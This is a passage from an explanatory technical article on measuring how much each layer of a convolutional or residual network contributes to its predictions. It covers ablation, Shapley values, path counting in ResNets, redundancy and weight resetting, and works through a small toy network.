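# Measuring how much each layer of a convolutional neural network contributes to its predictions

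## How a convolutional network processes an image, and what layer relevance can mean

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into numbers, usually one score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". It does so in stages called layers. The first layer works on the pixels, each later layer works on numbers that earlier layers produced, and the last layer outputs the class scores. A training algorithm sets the numbers inside the layers, called weights. It starts from random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's scores for labelled images with the correct labels and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

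Layer relevance is an umbrella term for any number meant to measure how much a layer matters. Engineers want such numbers when shrinking a network, and researchers want them when studying how a network arrives at an answer. "Matters" has several meanings, and because of how the layers work, a layer can score high on one and low on another.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns its input channels into new grids, called feature maps, which become the input channels of the next layer. It does this by sliding a kernel, a small grid of weights, across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds the products to get one value in the feature map. For example, a 3×3 kernel whose rows all read −1, 0, 1 gives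 0 over a patch of fives and 27 over a patch whose columns hold 0, 0 and 9. This kernel therefore responds to vertical edges, and its feature map shows where they are. When the input has several channels, the kernel has a separate slice of weights for each, and the layer adds the results. A layer with 64 kernels, also called filters, produces 64 feature maps.

The size of the output depends on the stride, which is the distance the kernel moves at each step, and the padding, which is a border of zeros around the input. For an input of width i, a kernel of width k, padding p and stride s, the output width is (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. A 5×5 input with padding 1, stride 2 and a 3×3 kernel therefore gives a 3×3 map. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, also write the operation as a matrix. Sliding a 3×3 kernel over a 4×4 input amounts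 to multiplying 16 input values by a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Only 36 of its 64 entries can be nonzero, and those 36 repeat the same nine weights. Convolution is thus a linear map with many connections missing and the rest sharing weights. One value in a feature map (a unit) depends on a small patch of the layer's input, and a change to one weight affects every position in the image.

After the convolution, the layer adds a constant, the bias, to each feature map and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every value z with max(0, z). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear function, and extra layers would add nothing. The ReLU also discards information, since −1 and −100 both become 0.

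Pooling layers shrink the feature maps. Max pooling divides a map into small windows and keeps the largest value in each, while average pooling keeps the mean. Shifting a feature by one pixel often leaves the pooled value unchanged.

Many networks add batch normalization between the convolution and the ReLU. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. For each feature map, batch normalization computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the values over all positions and all images in the current training batch, then replaces each value z with γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β. The network learns the scale γ and shift β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, the network uses fixed estimates of μ and σ² from the training data, so the step becomes another linear operation. These estimates describe the values that the trained layers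 produce, so they no longer fit once a layer has new weights. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, recompute the statistics when they put random weights into a layer. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, randomize the convolution but leave the normalization unchanged. This difference affects the result of randomizing a layer.

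The last layers form the classifier. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every input value. The final fully connected layer has one unit per class, and its outputs are the raw class scores, called logits. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an effect can appear in a measure computed on logits but not in one computed on probabilities.

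### Sequential and residual networks

VGG, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, is the standard example of a sequential network, in which each layer takes input only from the layer before it. In Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), a 224×224 image passes through a stack of 3×3 convolutions, each followed by a ReLU. Five max-pooling layers each halve the width and height, and the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. Two consecutive 3×3 layers give a unit a receptive field (the area of the input image that can influence it) of 5×5 pixels, and three give 7×7. The common 16-layer version has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each class in ImageNet, the photograph collection that most of this research relies on.

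VGG's convolutional stage turns the image into a 7×7 grid with 512 channels, or 25,088 numbers. Each of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer has a weight for every one of those numbers, which comes to about 103 million weights. This one layer, out of sixteen, therefore holds about three quarters of the network's 138 million weights. But a layer's share of the weights does not indicate how much it contributes to the predictions.

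Sequential networks stop improving at some depth. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet and found that the deeper one made slightly more errors, 28.54% against 27.94%. Overfitting was not the cause, because the deeper network also did worse on its own training images. In principle it could have matched the shallower network by letting the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution. He and colleagues therefore built the pass-through into the design. In a residual network, or ResNet, a group of layers computes a correction, and the network adds this correction to the group's own input:

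yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ₋₁ is the input of block i, fᵢ is the branch (typically two or three convolutions with their normalizations and ReLUs), and the skip connection carries the separate yᵢ₋₁ term. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, below the 27.88% of its 18-layer counterpart. Where a block changes the size or number of the feature maps, its input no longer has the same shape as the branch's output, so the skip connection usually has its own small convolution, called the projection or downsampling layer. At the end, a ResNet averages each feature map to one number and feeds the averages to a single fully connected layer.

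The difference shows when one writes out three stages of each kind. The sequential network computes y₃ = f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))), one function inside another. The residual network computes

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂)

which looks like a ready-made division of credit, with one term per block. It is not quite that. The input y₁ of the second branch already contains the first branch's output, so f₂(y₁) is partly block 1's doing. The sum is also exact only under a condition that He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) spell out in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*: nothing may act on the signal after the addition or along the skip connection. The original ResNet applies a ReLU after each addition, and the projections break the rule as well.

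*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) expands the residual formula in another way. At every block the signal can enter the branch or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output, or eight in the case above. A sequential network has a single path at this level of description. (Individual units form many paths in either design, but in a sequential network they all have the same length.) Deleting one block from a residual network leaves half of the block-level paths intact, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path.

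Studies use the word "layer" for different units. Veit and colleagues remove whole residual blocks, while Gavrikov and colleagues randomize single convolutions inside the blocks. A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks containing 48 convolutions, and we can infer little about how the convolutions rank from how the blocks rank, or vice versa.

### The questions inside "how relevant is this layer?"

Researchers have attached at least six different questions to the phrase. Each comes with its own procedure and its own kind of number.

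| Question | What the researcher does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prediction survive without the layer? | Removes the layer or replaces its output (ablation) | A rise in error or a change in a logit |
| Did its weights need training? | Restores the weights from before training (re-initialization) or draws new random ones (re-randomization) | A rise in error or a change in the probabilities |
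| How much of its input does it keep? | Fits a decoder that rebuilds the layer's input from its output | The fraction of the input's variance that the decoder recovers |
| How readable is the class in its output? | Trains a small classifier (a probe) on the output | The probe's error rate |
| What share of the prediction passes through its units? | Divides the score among the units (attribution) | A signed share for each unit |
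| Along which paths does that share travel? | Divides the score among chains of units or blocks | A signed share for each path |

The answers to these questions can differ widely, as an artificial case shows. Suppose one layer in a sequential network has learned to copy its input exactly. Removing it changes nothing, so it is irrelevant by the first question. Replacing its weights with random ones scrambles the input to later layers, so it is vital by the second. The layer keeps all of its input, and the class is exactly as readable after it as before it. The whole prediction passes through it, but this is true of every layer in a sequential network, so the total share cannot rank such layers.

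Real networks show milder versions of the same split. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that a layer can never add information about the class that its input lacked, yet they found that a simple linear classifier does better and better on deeper layers. Their illustration is a photograph of a lion next to a dump of raw bytes that holds more information than the photograph. Only one of the two helps a person who has to run. What deep layers gain is convenience for the final classifier, and a measure of information content is blind to it. For sequence models, *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that the layer where a probe reads a variable best was never the layer whose perturbation did the most damage, in any of the pretrained models tested. (The perturbation erased a single direction in the layer's output, which is much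 gentler than removing the layer.)

The question about paths is the most recent of the six that researchers have tried to measure. Two layers may each have units with large shares of the prediction, even if little of it passes through a given pair of those units. A layer-by-layer list would not show this. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures* (2026) therefore assigns a joint relevance to sets of units in several layers, and checks it by switching those sets off separately and together.

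### One image or many, trained or in training

All six questions leave open which images they concern. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish explaining one decision (why the network classified this image as a boat) from interpreting a class in general (what the network associates with boats). They apply this distinction to pixels, but it also applies to layers. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, found that for any one image, 5 to 10 of the 5,484 filters in an image classifier accounted for the prediction. Some filters, such as one that responds to glare, recurred across images and classes, but the full set differed from image to image.

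Measuring contributions over a dataset requires a rule for combining the results from single images, and that rule can hide a channel's effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes a table of contributions for selected blocks of a ResNet-50, with a row for every channel and a column for each of 50,000 ImageNet images. If a channel adds 2 to the winning logit on half of the images and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average contribution is zero, even though it changed the logit on every image. Averaging the absolute values would put it near the top. Accuracy has a different weakness. Each answer is either right or wrong, so accuracy becomes informative only over many images, and it misses any change from one wrong answer to another. Gavrikov and colleagues avoid this by comparing the full list of class probabilities for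 each image before and after they randomize a layer, then averaging the difference over 10,000 images.

What a layer does in the finished network also differs from what it did while the network was learning. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) measured both, using the residual blocks that do not change the size of the maps. In a trained 152-layer ResNet with 31.74% error on ImageNet, resetting one such block to its initial random weights raised the error to 32.42% on average, which suggests that the training of any single block hardly mattered. New networks trained with all of these blocks frozen at their random weights had an error of 35.75%, compared with 41.50% when the blocks were removed. The untrained blocks therefore lowered the error by almost six percentage points when the other layers trained around them. This benefit is not general, because in the 50-layer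 network the error was higher with frozen blocks (44.36%) than without them (41.50%). These results are also not directly comparable with the resetting results, since Zhang and colleagues reset blocks one at a time but froze and removed them all together.

Veit and colleagues examined the gradient, the signal used in training to adjust each weight. In a ResNet with 54 blocks, almost all of the gradient came through paths that enter between 5 and 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of all paths. This result describes training and does not establish which paths carry the trained network's prediction for a given photograph.

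The same separation appears in more recent work on language models. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) measured how much removing each layer hurts a trained model and how much each layer's weights change when the model learns a new task. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion weights, the two rankings ran in opposite directions, with the removal of early layers doing the most harm and the weights of late layers changing the most. Convolutional networks may behave differently, but how much a layer's weights change during training is a poor measure of its importance afterwards.

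### A toy network

Real networks are too large to check by hand, so the running example is a residual network with two blocks and a single number in place of each feature map. Its input is x = 1, and we treat its output as a logit.

| Step | Branch output | Value after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Input | none | y₀ = x = 1 |
| Block 1 adds max(0, 2y) | max(0, 2 × 1) = 2 | y₁ = 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Block 2 adds max(0, y − 2) | max(0, 3 − 2) = 1 | y₂ = 3 + 1 = 4 |

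Block 1 has a weight of 2 and no bias. Block 2 has a weight of 1 and a bias of −2, so its branch outputs zero unless its input exceeds 2. The network has no batch normalization and its skip connections pass their input on unchanged, so the sum from the previous section, 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, is exact.

The toy network departs from good practice by placing each ReLU at the end of the branch, just before the addition. Its blocks can therefore raise the signal but never lower it, whereas blocks in real ResNets can do both. Kaiming He and colleagues tried the toy's arrangement in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the error rose from 6.61% to 7.84%.

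With the same weights but x = 0.5, block 1 gives y₁ = 1.5, the branch of block 2 outputs max(0, −0.5) = 0, and the final value is 1.5. For x ≥ 0, the network computes 3x when x ≤ 2/3 and 6x − 2 when x > 2/3.

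## Removing a layer from a trained network

Ablation is the most direct way to measure a layer's relevance. A researcher disables one layer of a trained network, leaves all other weights unchanged, and takes the size of the resulting change in output as the layer's relevance. Over a test set, this is usually the drop in accuracy. For a single image, it is the drop in a logit, which also reflects changes too small to alter the predicted class.

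### What takes the layer's place

Removing a layer leaves the next one without an input, so it needs a replacement. The simplest choice is to skip the removed layer and pass its input to the next one. In a residual network, this means setting the branch output to zero, because the skip connection already carries the input. In a sequential network, skipping works only if the layer's input and output have the same shape. Setting the layer's whole output to zero is always possible there, but it is useless for comparing layers. Whichever layer is zeroed, the later layers get the same zeros for every image, so the network gives every image the same scores.

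Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that, in language models, there is no reason to expect a component's neutral output to be zero. Mean ablation instead replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input. Optimal ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares with the other methods, uses the constant that least harms the model's performance.

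The toy network shows how much the choice matters. Suppose it receives only the inputs 0 and 1, equally often. At x = 0 both branches output 0, and at x = 1 they output 2 and 1, so their mean outputs are 1 and 0.5. The intact network outputs 4 at x = 1.

| Replacement for the branch output | Fall in the logit at x = 1, block 1 | Fall in the logit at x = 1, block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (skipping the block) | 3 | 1 |
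| Mean output | 2 | 0.5 |
| Output on the other input, x = 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Best constant (1.6 for block 1, 0.5 for block 2) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The best constants here minimize the squared difference from the intact network's outputs, summed over both inputs. Skipping block 1 changes the output by more than the 2 that it adds, because block 2 then receives 1 instead of 3 and adds nothing. Block 1 has the larger effect in every row, but the ratio of its effect to block 2's ranges from 1.6 to 4. Mean ablation also changes the output for inputs to which a block adds nothing. At x = 0, for example, replacing block 1's contribution with its mean raises the output from 0 to 1.

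The least damaging replacement depends on the network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed increasing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing the maps with their means did significantly more damage than zeroing them. For language models, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the reverse. The ReLU may explain the difference. A feature map that responds to something rare is zero on most images, so the next layer often receives zeros from it and may almost never receive its mean.

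### Effects that do not add up

Skipping block 1 of the toy network lowers the output by 3, and skipping block 2 lowers it by 1. Skipping both lowers the output by 3, to 1, which is less than the 4 obtained by adding the separate drops. Block 2 contributes nothing when block 1 is skipped, so the drop from skipping block 1 already includes block 2's contribution. Adding the two drops counts that contribution twice.

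The Shapley value, from game theory, is a rule for dividing the total in such cases. Starting with no blocks, one adds them back one at a time, records how much each raises the output, and averages each block's increases over every possible order. Adding block 1 first raises the output from 1 to 3, and adding block 2 then raises it to 4. In the other order, adding block 2 leaves the output at 1, and adding block 1 then raises it to 4. The Shapley values are therefore (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 for block 1 and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for block 2. They sum to 3, the total increase from adding both blocks.

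*Neuron ranking* (2019) applies this rule to units of convolutional networks. Since n units have 2ⁿ subsets, larger networks require sampling. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives estimates for all 17,216 filters that precede the logits in the image classifier Inception-v3. Plain sampling took about 100,000 samples, and a more selective scheme took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. A handful of filters strongly affected accuracy, while removing 20 random ones did not change it.

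### Deleting blocks from VGG and ResNet

The best-known layer ablation is by Veit and colleagues, who trained a 15-layer VGG and a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10. They gave each VGG layer 128 channels so that they could skip any layer without a shape mismatch. They removed one residual branch at a time from the ResNet and kept the skip connection, including any projection on it. They did not train either network to handle missing layers.

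Skipping any single layer of the VGG raised its error to about 90%, which is chance level for ten classes. Removing a block from the ResNet usually had no noticeable effect, except for the downsampling blocks, which change the size of the feature maps. Removing one of those raised the error only modestly. A 200-layer ResNet with 66 blocks gave similar results on ImageNet, although removing its downsampling blocks had a larger effect.

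Veit and colleagues then deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once, and the error rose smoothly with the number of missing blocks. With ten gone, it was around 20%, roughly triple the 6.10% error of an intact network of this kind, though they describe the loss up to that point as slight. With twenty gone, performance fell severely. They also swapped random pairs of blocks, which put blocks in positions they never occupied in training. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling.

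### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explain this resilience by the number of paths that remain. A network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths, and removing ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of them, or about one in a thousand. Their figure of roughly one in a million appears to be a mistake. The number of paths that enter exactly k branches is the binomial coefficient C(54, k), so most paths have a medium length, and more than 95% of them enter between 19 and 35 branches.

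Removing blocks eliminates a larger share of long paths than of short ones. If d of n blocks are removed, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x), where length is the number of branches a path enters. Removing 10 of 54 blocks leaves 34% of the paths that enter 5 branches, 1.5% of those that enter 17 and 0.04% of those that enter 27.

Almost all of the gradient travels along short paths, which pass through 5 to 17 branches and are 10 to 34 layers deep. Veit and colleagues found this by running a batch of images forward through the whole network, then sending the gradient back along a single random path, through the branch at k blocks and through the skip connection at all others. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. They multiplied its average size at each k by the number of paths of that length to get the total gradient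 those paths carry. As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which keeps the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% with normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Veit et al. (2016) conclude that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, because it gets worse gradually as it loses layers, just as an ensemble does as it loses members. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports this idea with a 14-layer network that has ten parallel branches in each block. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, almost the same as the 6.37% of a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of weights.

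The number of paths overstates the number of members, however. *Wider or Deeper* (2016) argues that the number of sub-networks grows only linearly with depth. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, note that the paths share weights, so they are not independent as the members of a real ensemble are. They also work out what the sum over paths looks like. If a small factor λ scales each branch, the output of n blocks is

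yₙ = y₀ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(y₀) + λ² Σᵢ﹤ⱼ fⱼ′(y₀) fᵢ(y₀) + …

The first sum has one term for each block and the second has one for each pair. Each pair contributes the output of the earlier branch times the slope of the later one, not fⱼ(fᵢ(y₀)), as one might expect from picturing a signal running through both branches. With λ = 1 and x = 1, the terms shown give 1 + (2 + 0) + 0 = 3 for the toy network, whose real output is 4. Block 2 outputs zero for every input up to 2, so it would output zero for the original signal of 1 or block 1's addition of 2 alone, but it outputs 1 for their sum of 3, which a smooth expansion around y₀ misses.

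Counting paths also doesn't explain why a block still works when its input has changed. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes that the blocks between two downsampling steps, called a stage, all work on the same set of features. The first block makes a rough estimate of them and the later ones refine it. Removing a block would then give the next one a rougher estimate of the same features. Shuffling would be mostly harmless for the same reason, since Veit and colleagues could only swap blocks with matching shapes, so each block stayed in its stage.

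Greff and colleagues tested whether blocks refine an estimate, using a 50-layer ResNet and 5,000 ImageNet images. If they do, their outputs should on average equal the final output of the stage. In the first three stages, the average difference was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block, but the last stage deviated from this pattern. Their account also fits the larger effect of removing downsampling blocks, which begin a new set of features. It is compatible with the path view, but it changes how to interpret a small drop in accuracy when a block is removed. The block may have done useful work that later blocks could manage without, though with some loss of precision.

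### Removing some of a layer's filters

Removing only part of a layer avoids the all-or-nothing result that Veit and colleagues got for VGG. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers, on ImageNet. For each filter in a layer, they removed a group consisting of that filter and the filters with the most similar weights. Each group made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the layer. This is a severe test because it also removes the filters most likely to substitute for the chosen one.

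Removing 10% of a layer's filters had the largest effect in the 11th and 15th convolutions (layers 33 and 46 if normalization, ReLU and pooling steps are also counted). At 25%, these two stood out less because the effect had grown much larger in several earlier layers, including the 3rd, 6th and 7th convolutions. Removing filters from the 13th had little effect at either level. The ranking of layers therefore depends on how much of each layer is removed. The same percentage also removes different numbers of filters from different layers. For example, 10% is about 6 filters in the first layer and 51 in the last.

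The ranking of layers also depends on the class. For one of the ImageNet classes that Meyes and colleagues examined, removing 10% of the filters in the 3rd or 7th convolution harmed performance much more than it did for the other classes shown, while removing 10% in the 11th harmed it less. Performance on some classes improved, mostly after small removals in layers that mattered little overall.

Meyes and colleagues removed a filter from this VGG-19 by setting its weights and bias to zero. The convolution then outputs zero, but the network's batch normalization turns this into β − γμ/√(σ² + ε), which is the same for every image and need not be zero. Setting γ and β to zero as well ensures that the feature map is zero.

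Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) show in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that an average over classes can hide a large effect. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognize 365 kinds of places, then removed single filters. Removing a filter in the fifth convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a fall of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing any single filter in the three layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%, but for more than half of the filters in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

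Picking out the worst of 365 classes will turn up some large drops by chance, particularly with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore applied the same procedure to random directions, which are mixtures of all the filters in a layer. The worst-class drops were smaller for these than for real filters, so picking the worst class does not fully explain the specialization. They also removed filters one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters lowered that accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random filters had a negligible effect.

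This qualifies an earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues that, in their CIFAR-10 networks, filters that respond mainly to one class mattered less than others. The rank correlation between a filter's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.43. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a filter's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the damage to the worst-hit class quite well.

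The effect of removing a very small part of a network can be hard to distinguish from noise. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, zeroed individual weights in LeNet-5, a small network, and in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. At best, only about a quarter of the 10% of weights whose removal reduced accuracy most were also among the largest 10%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. In the two ResNets, however, removing one weight changed accuracy by little more than the noise, so the comparison is most reliable for LeNet-5.

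### When removal changes little

A layer can matter even if the network does equally well without it, because another part of the network may be able to do the same job. For example, if two filters detect the same edge and the next layer needs only one of them, removing either filter changes nothing, but removing both does serious damage. Testing the filters one at a time would give each a relevance of zero, although the network depends on the pair.

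Meyes and colleagues found redundant pairs of units in a small fully connected network that recognizes handwritten digits. Removing both units in one pair made the network misclassify more than half of the images of a 6, but removing either unit alone left it able to classify those same images correctly. They suggest that redundancy also explains why the 13th convolutional layer of VGG-19 seemed to matter so little.

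The training method affects how redundant a network is. Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout, which switches off random units during training, favors networks that store the same information in several places. They also found that convolutional networks trained with batch normalization withstand the removal of feature maps much better than networks trained without it. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, single filters in that layer became less important to any class, and filters in the fourth layer became more important. A small drop in performance after a layer is removed may therefore reflect how the network was trained as much as what the layer does.

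A related problem is that later layers can partly compensate for the removed layer. Researchers have observed this in language models, where it is called self-repair. We would expect something similar in ResNets if the refinement account is right, since a block that corrects an estimate has more to correct when the previous block is missing.

The usual remedy is to remove components in groups. If the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single effects, the components may be compensating for each other. If it is less than the sum, as in the toy network (3 against 4), one component depends on another. Kousar and Zia (2026) report an example of the first case in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is an image classifier with convolutional early stages, followed by stages that combine information across the image using attention and Mamba blocks.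 In the smallest version, removing any one of the six attention blocks lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Removing all six lowers it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the single effects.

Measuring accuracy can exaggerate this effect, though. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 logits and each of two blocks adds 2 to the lead. Removing either block leaves the answer correct, but removing both makes it wrong, even though the blocks do separate work and their effects on the logit add up exactly. Joint damage above the sum is therefore better evidence of redundancy when measured in logits. Kousar and Zia addressed the problem differently, by also disturbing the six blocks with scrambled signals of the same size. The joint effect of those disturbances also exceeded the sum of their single effects, but was at most 2.5 times as large. So some of the sevenfold increase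 would have occurred with any disturbance of that size, but most of it depended on what the blocks compute.

How useful a channel is and how hard it is to replace are separate properties, even among channels in the same layer. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) reports this separation in VGG, ResNet and MobileNet, and a weaker one in a pilot on ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network.

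### When removal changes a lot

A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. Removing a layer takes away its computation, but it also gives every later layer an input unlike any it received in training. Veit and colleagues expected removing a layer to break both of their networks for this reason. In VGG, every removal reduced accuracy to chance, so the experiment cannot show whether all the layers are essential or whether each is just unable to process the output of the layer two places before it. It also cannot rank the layers.

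The problem appears even in the toy network. With inputs of 0 and 1, block 2 of the intact network receives only 0 or 3. At x = 1, skipping block 1 gives block 2 a value of 1, and mean ablation gives it 2. Resample ablation has the same problem, because although the replacement is a real output of block 1, the skip connection adds it to the signal of a different input, and the sum is again 1.

Shapley values make the problem worse because they average over networks with many blocks missing. If n blocks are restored in random order, the number of others still missing when a given block is restored is equally likely to be any value from 0 to n − 1. For a ResNet with 54 blocks, at least 20 others are missing in 63% of the orders. Veit and colleagues found that performance had already fallen severely with 20 blocks removed, which means that much of a block's Shapley value would come from networks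 that barely work.

One repairable source of the mismatch is batch normalization, whose stored statistics fit only the intact network. Part of the measured drop in accuracy therefore comes from outdated statistics rather than the missing filters. *EagleEye* (2020) recommends freezing all weights and recomputing these statistics on a few batches of training images before measuring accuracy. In tests on pruned versions of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, accuracy after this correction was a better predictor than uncorrected accuracy of how accurate the pruned networks became with further training.

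Kousar and Zia offer a more general control. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds a disturbance to the signal on the skip connection. They add the same disturbance at the same place but with its channels shuffled, so it keeps its size but no longer matches what the block computed. If the shuffled version does equal harm, the drop in performance shows that the network is fragile at that point and is not evidence about the block's content.

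In the smallest MambaVision, removing the most damaging block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, which would normally make that block the most important one. Shuffled disturbances at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. Over all 12 blocks, the losses from real ablations and shuffled disturbances differed by just 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two classifiers built on attention alone, however, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more, respectively, than shuffled disturbances did.

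Ablating a block in MambaVision does little damage, 0.34 points on average against 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T, which leaves little room for a difference between the ablation and the shuffled control. Relative to total damage, the part that depends on content is about as large in MambaVision as in Swin-T, and much smaller than in DeiT-Small. Shuffling can also be unrealistically harsh, because it moves large values into channels that normally carry small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled version did 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control on MambaVision that flips the signs of randomly chosen channels and keeps their sizes, and got much the same result. They did not ablate the convolutional stages, so it remains unknown how much of the damage in a ResNet depends on content.

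The size of a disturbance also seems to matter in ResNets. When Chen and colleagues divided the largest 10% of ResNet-18's weights by a constant, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 79 points, compared with 3 points for a random 10%. But division changes large weights more than small ones. When they instead added the same number to every weight, accuracy fell by 45 points for the largest weights and 6 for the random ones. Large weights still mattered more, but part of their apparent importance under division came from the larger change to them.

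Another approach is to train the network with layers missing, so that removing one later produces less unfamiliar inputs for the rest. Stochastic depth does this by skipping random blocks in every batch. Veit and colleagues repeated their deletions on a ResNet trained this way and found it slightly more resilient, mainly because its downsampling blocks had become less critical. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs accounted for some of those blocks' importance in the ordinary ResNet, though the new training may also have changed what the blocks do. Retraining a network after removing a layer has the same drawback, because it measures whether the remaining layers can learn to do without the missing one rather than how much the original network relied on it.

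## Resetting a layer's learned weights

To reset a layer, the researcher leaves it in place but sets its weights back to random values, keeping the trained weights of all other layers. The layer's relevance is the resulting rise in error or fall in a logit, which measures how much the network depends on what the layer learned. Ablation, by contrast, removes everything the layer computes, including anything useful it would have computed with untrained weights. A network may depend on a layer but not on its training, because a random convolution is sometimes good enough for the layers that follow.

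### Three ways to reset a layer

Before training, a program draws every weight at random from a fixed distribution. The researcher saves a copy of these weights, called a checkpoint, and saves another after each epoch, which is one pass through the training images. Zhang and colleagues then test a layer of the finished network in three ways:

- Re-initialization loads the layer's weights from the checkpoint saved before training.
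- Rewinding loads them from a later checkpoint, which indicates how early in training the layer had learned what the finished network needs.
- Re-randomization draws new weights from the original distribution.

They do not retrain the network afterwards, since the other layers could then adapt to the change.

In the toy network, the trained weights are 2 for block 1 and 1 for block 2. Suppose these weights started at 0.5 and 0.9 and block 2's bias stayed at −2 throughout training. If only block 1 is re-initialized, block 2 receives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is too little to activate its branch, so the output is 1.5. If only block 2 is re-initialized, its branch adds max(0, 0.9 × 3 − 2) = 0.7 and the output is 3.7.

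| Change to the toy network at x = 1 | Output, block 1 changed | Output, block 2 changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Skip the block | 1 | 3 |
| Re-initialize the block | 1.5 | 3.7 |

Block 2 adds 1 to the output, but its training accounts for only 0.3 of that. The 0.3 figure holds only while block 1 keeps its trained weight. If both blocks had their initial weights, block 2 would receive 1.5 and add nothing. A reset therefore measures how much a layer's training contributes to the finished network, which can differ from what the untrained layer contributed at the start.

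The effect of re-randomizing a layer depends on the weights drawn, so a single draw is weak evidence about the layer's contribution. For example, the output rises to 5.5 if the new weight for block 2 is 1.5 and falls to 3 if it is −0.5.

### Critical and ambient layers

Zhang and colleagues call a layer critical if resetting it seriously harms the network, and ambient ("robust" in the 2022 journal version) if resetting it makes almost no difference. They set no numerical threshold because they found the contrast sharp enough without one.

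The simplest network tested has three fully connected layers of 256 units and a final classifier, and was trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Re-initializing the first layer greatly reduced accuracy, while re-initializing any other layer had very little effect. Re-randomizing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. The upper layers could therefore work without their training, but only if they kept the particular random weights they had started from.

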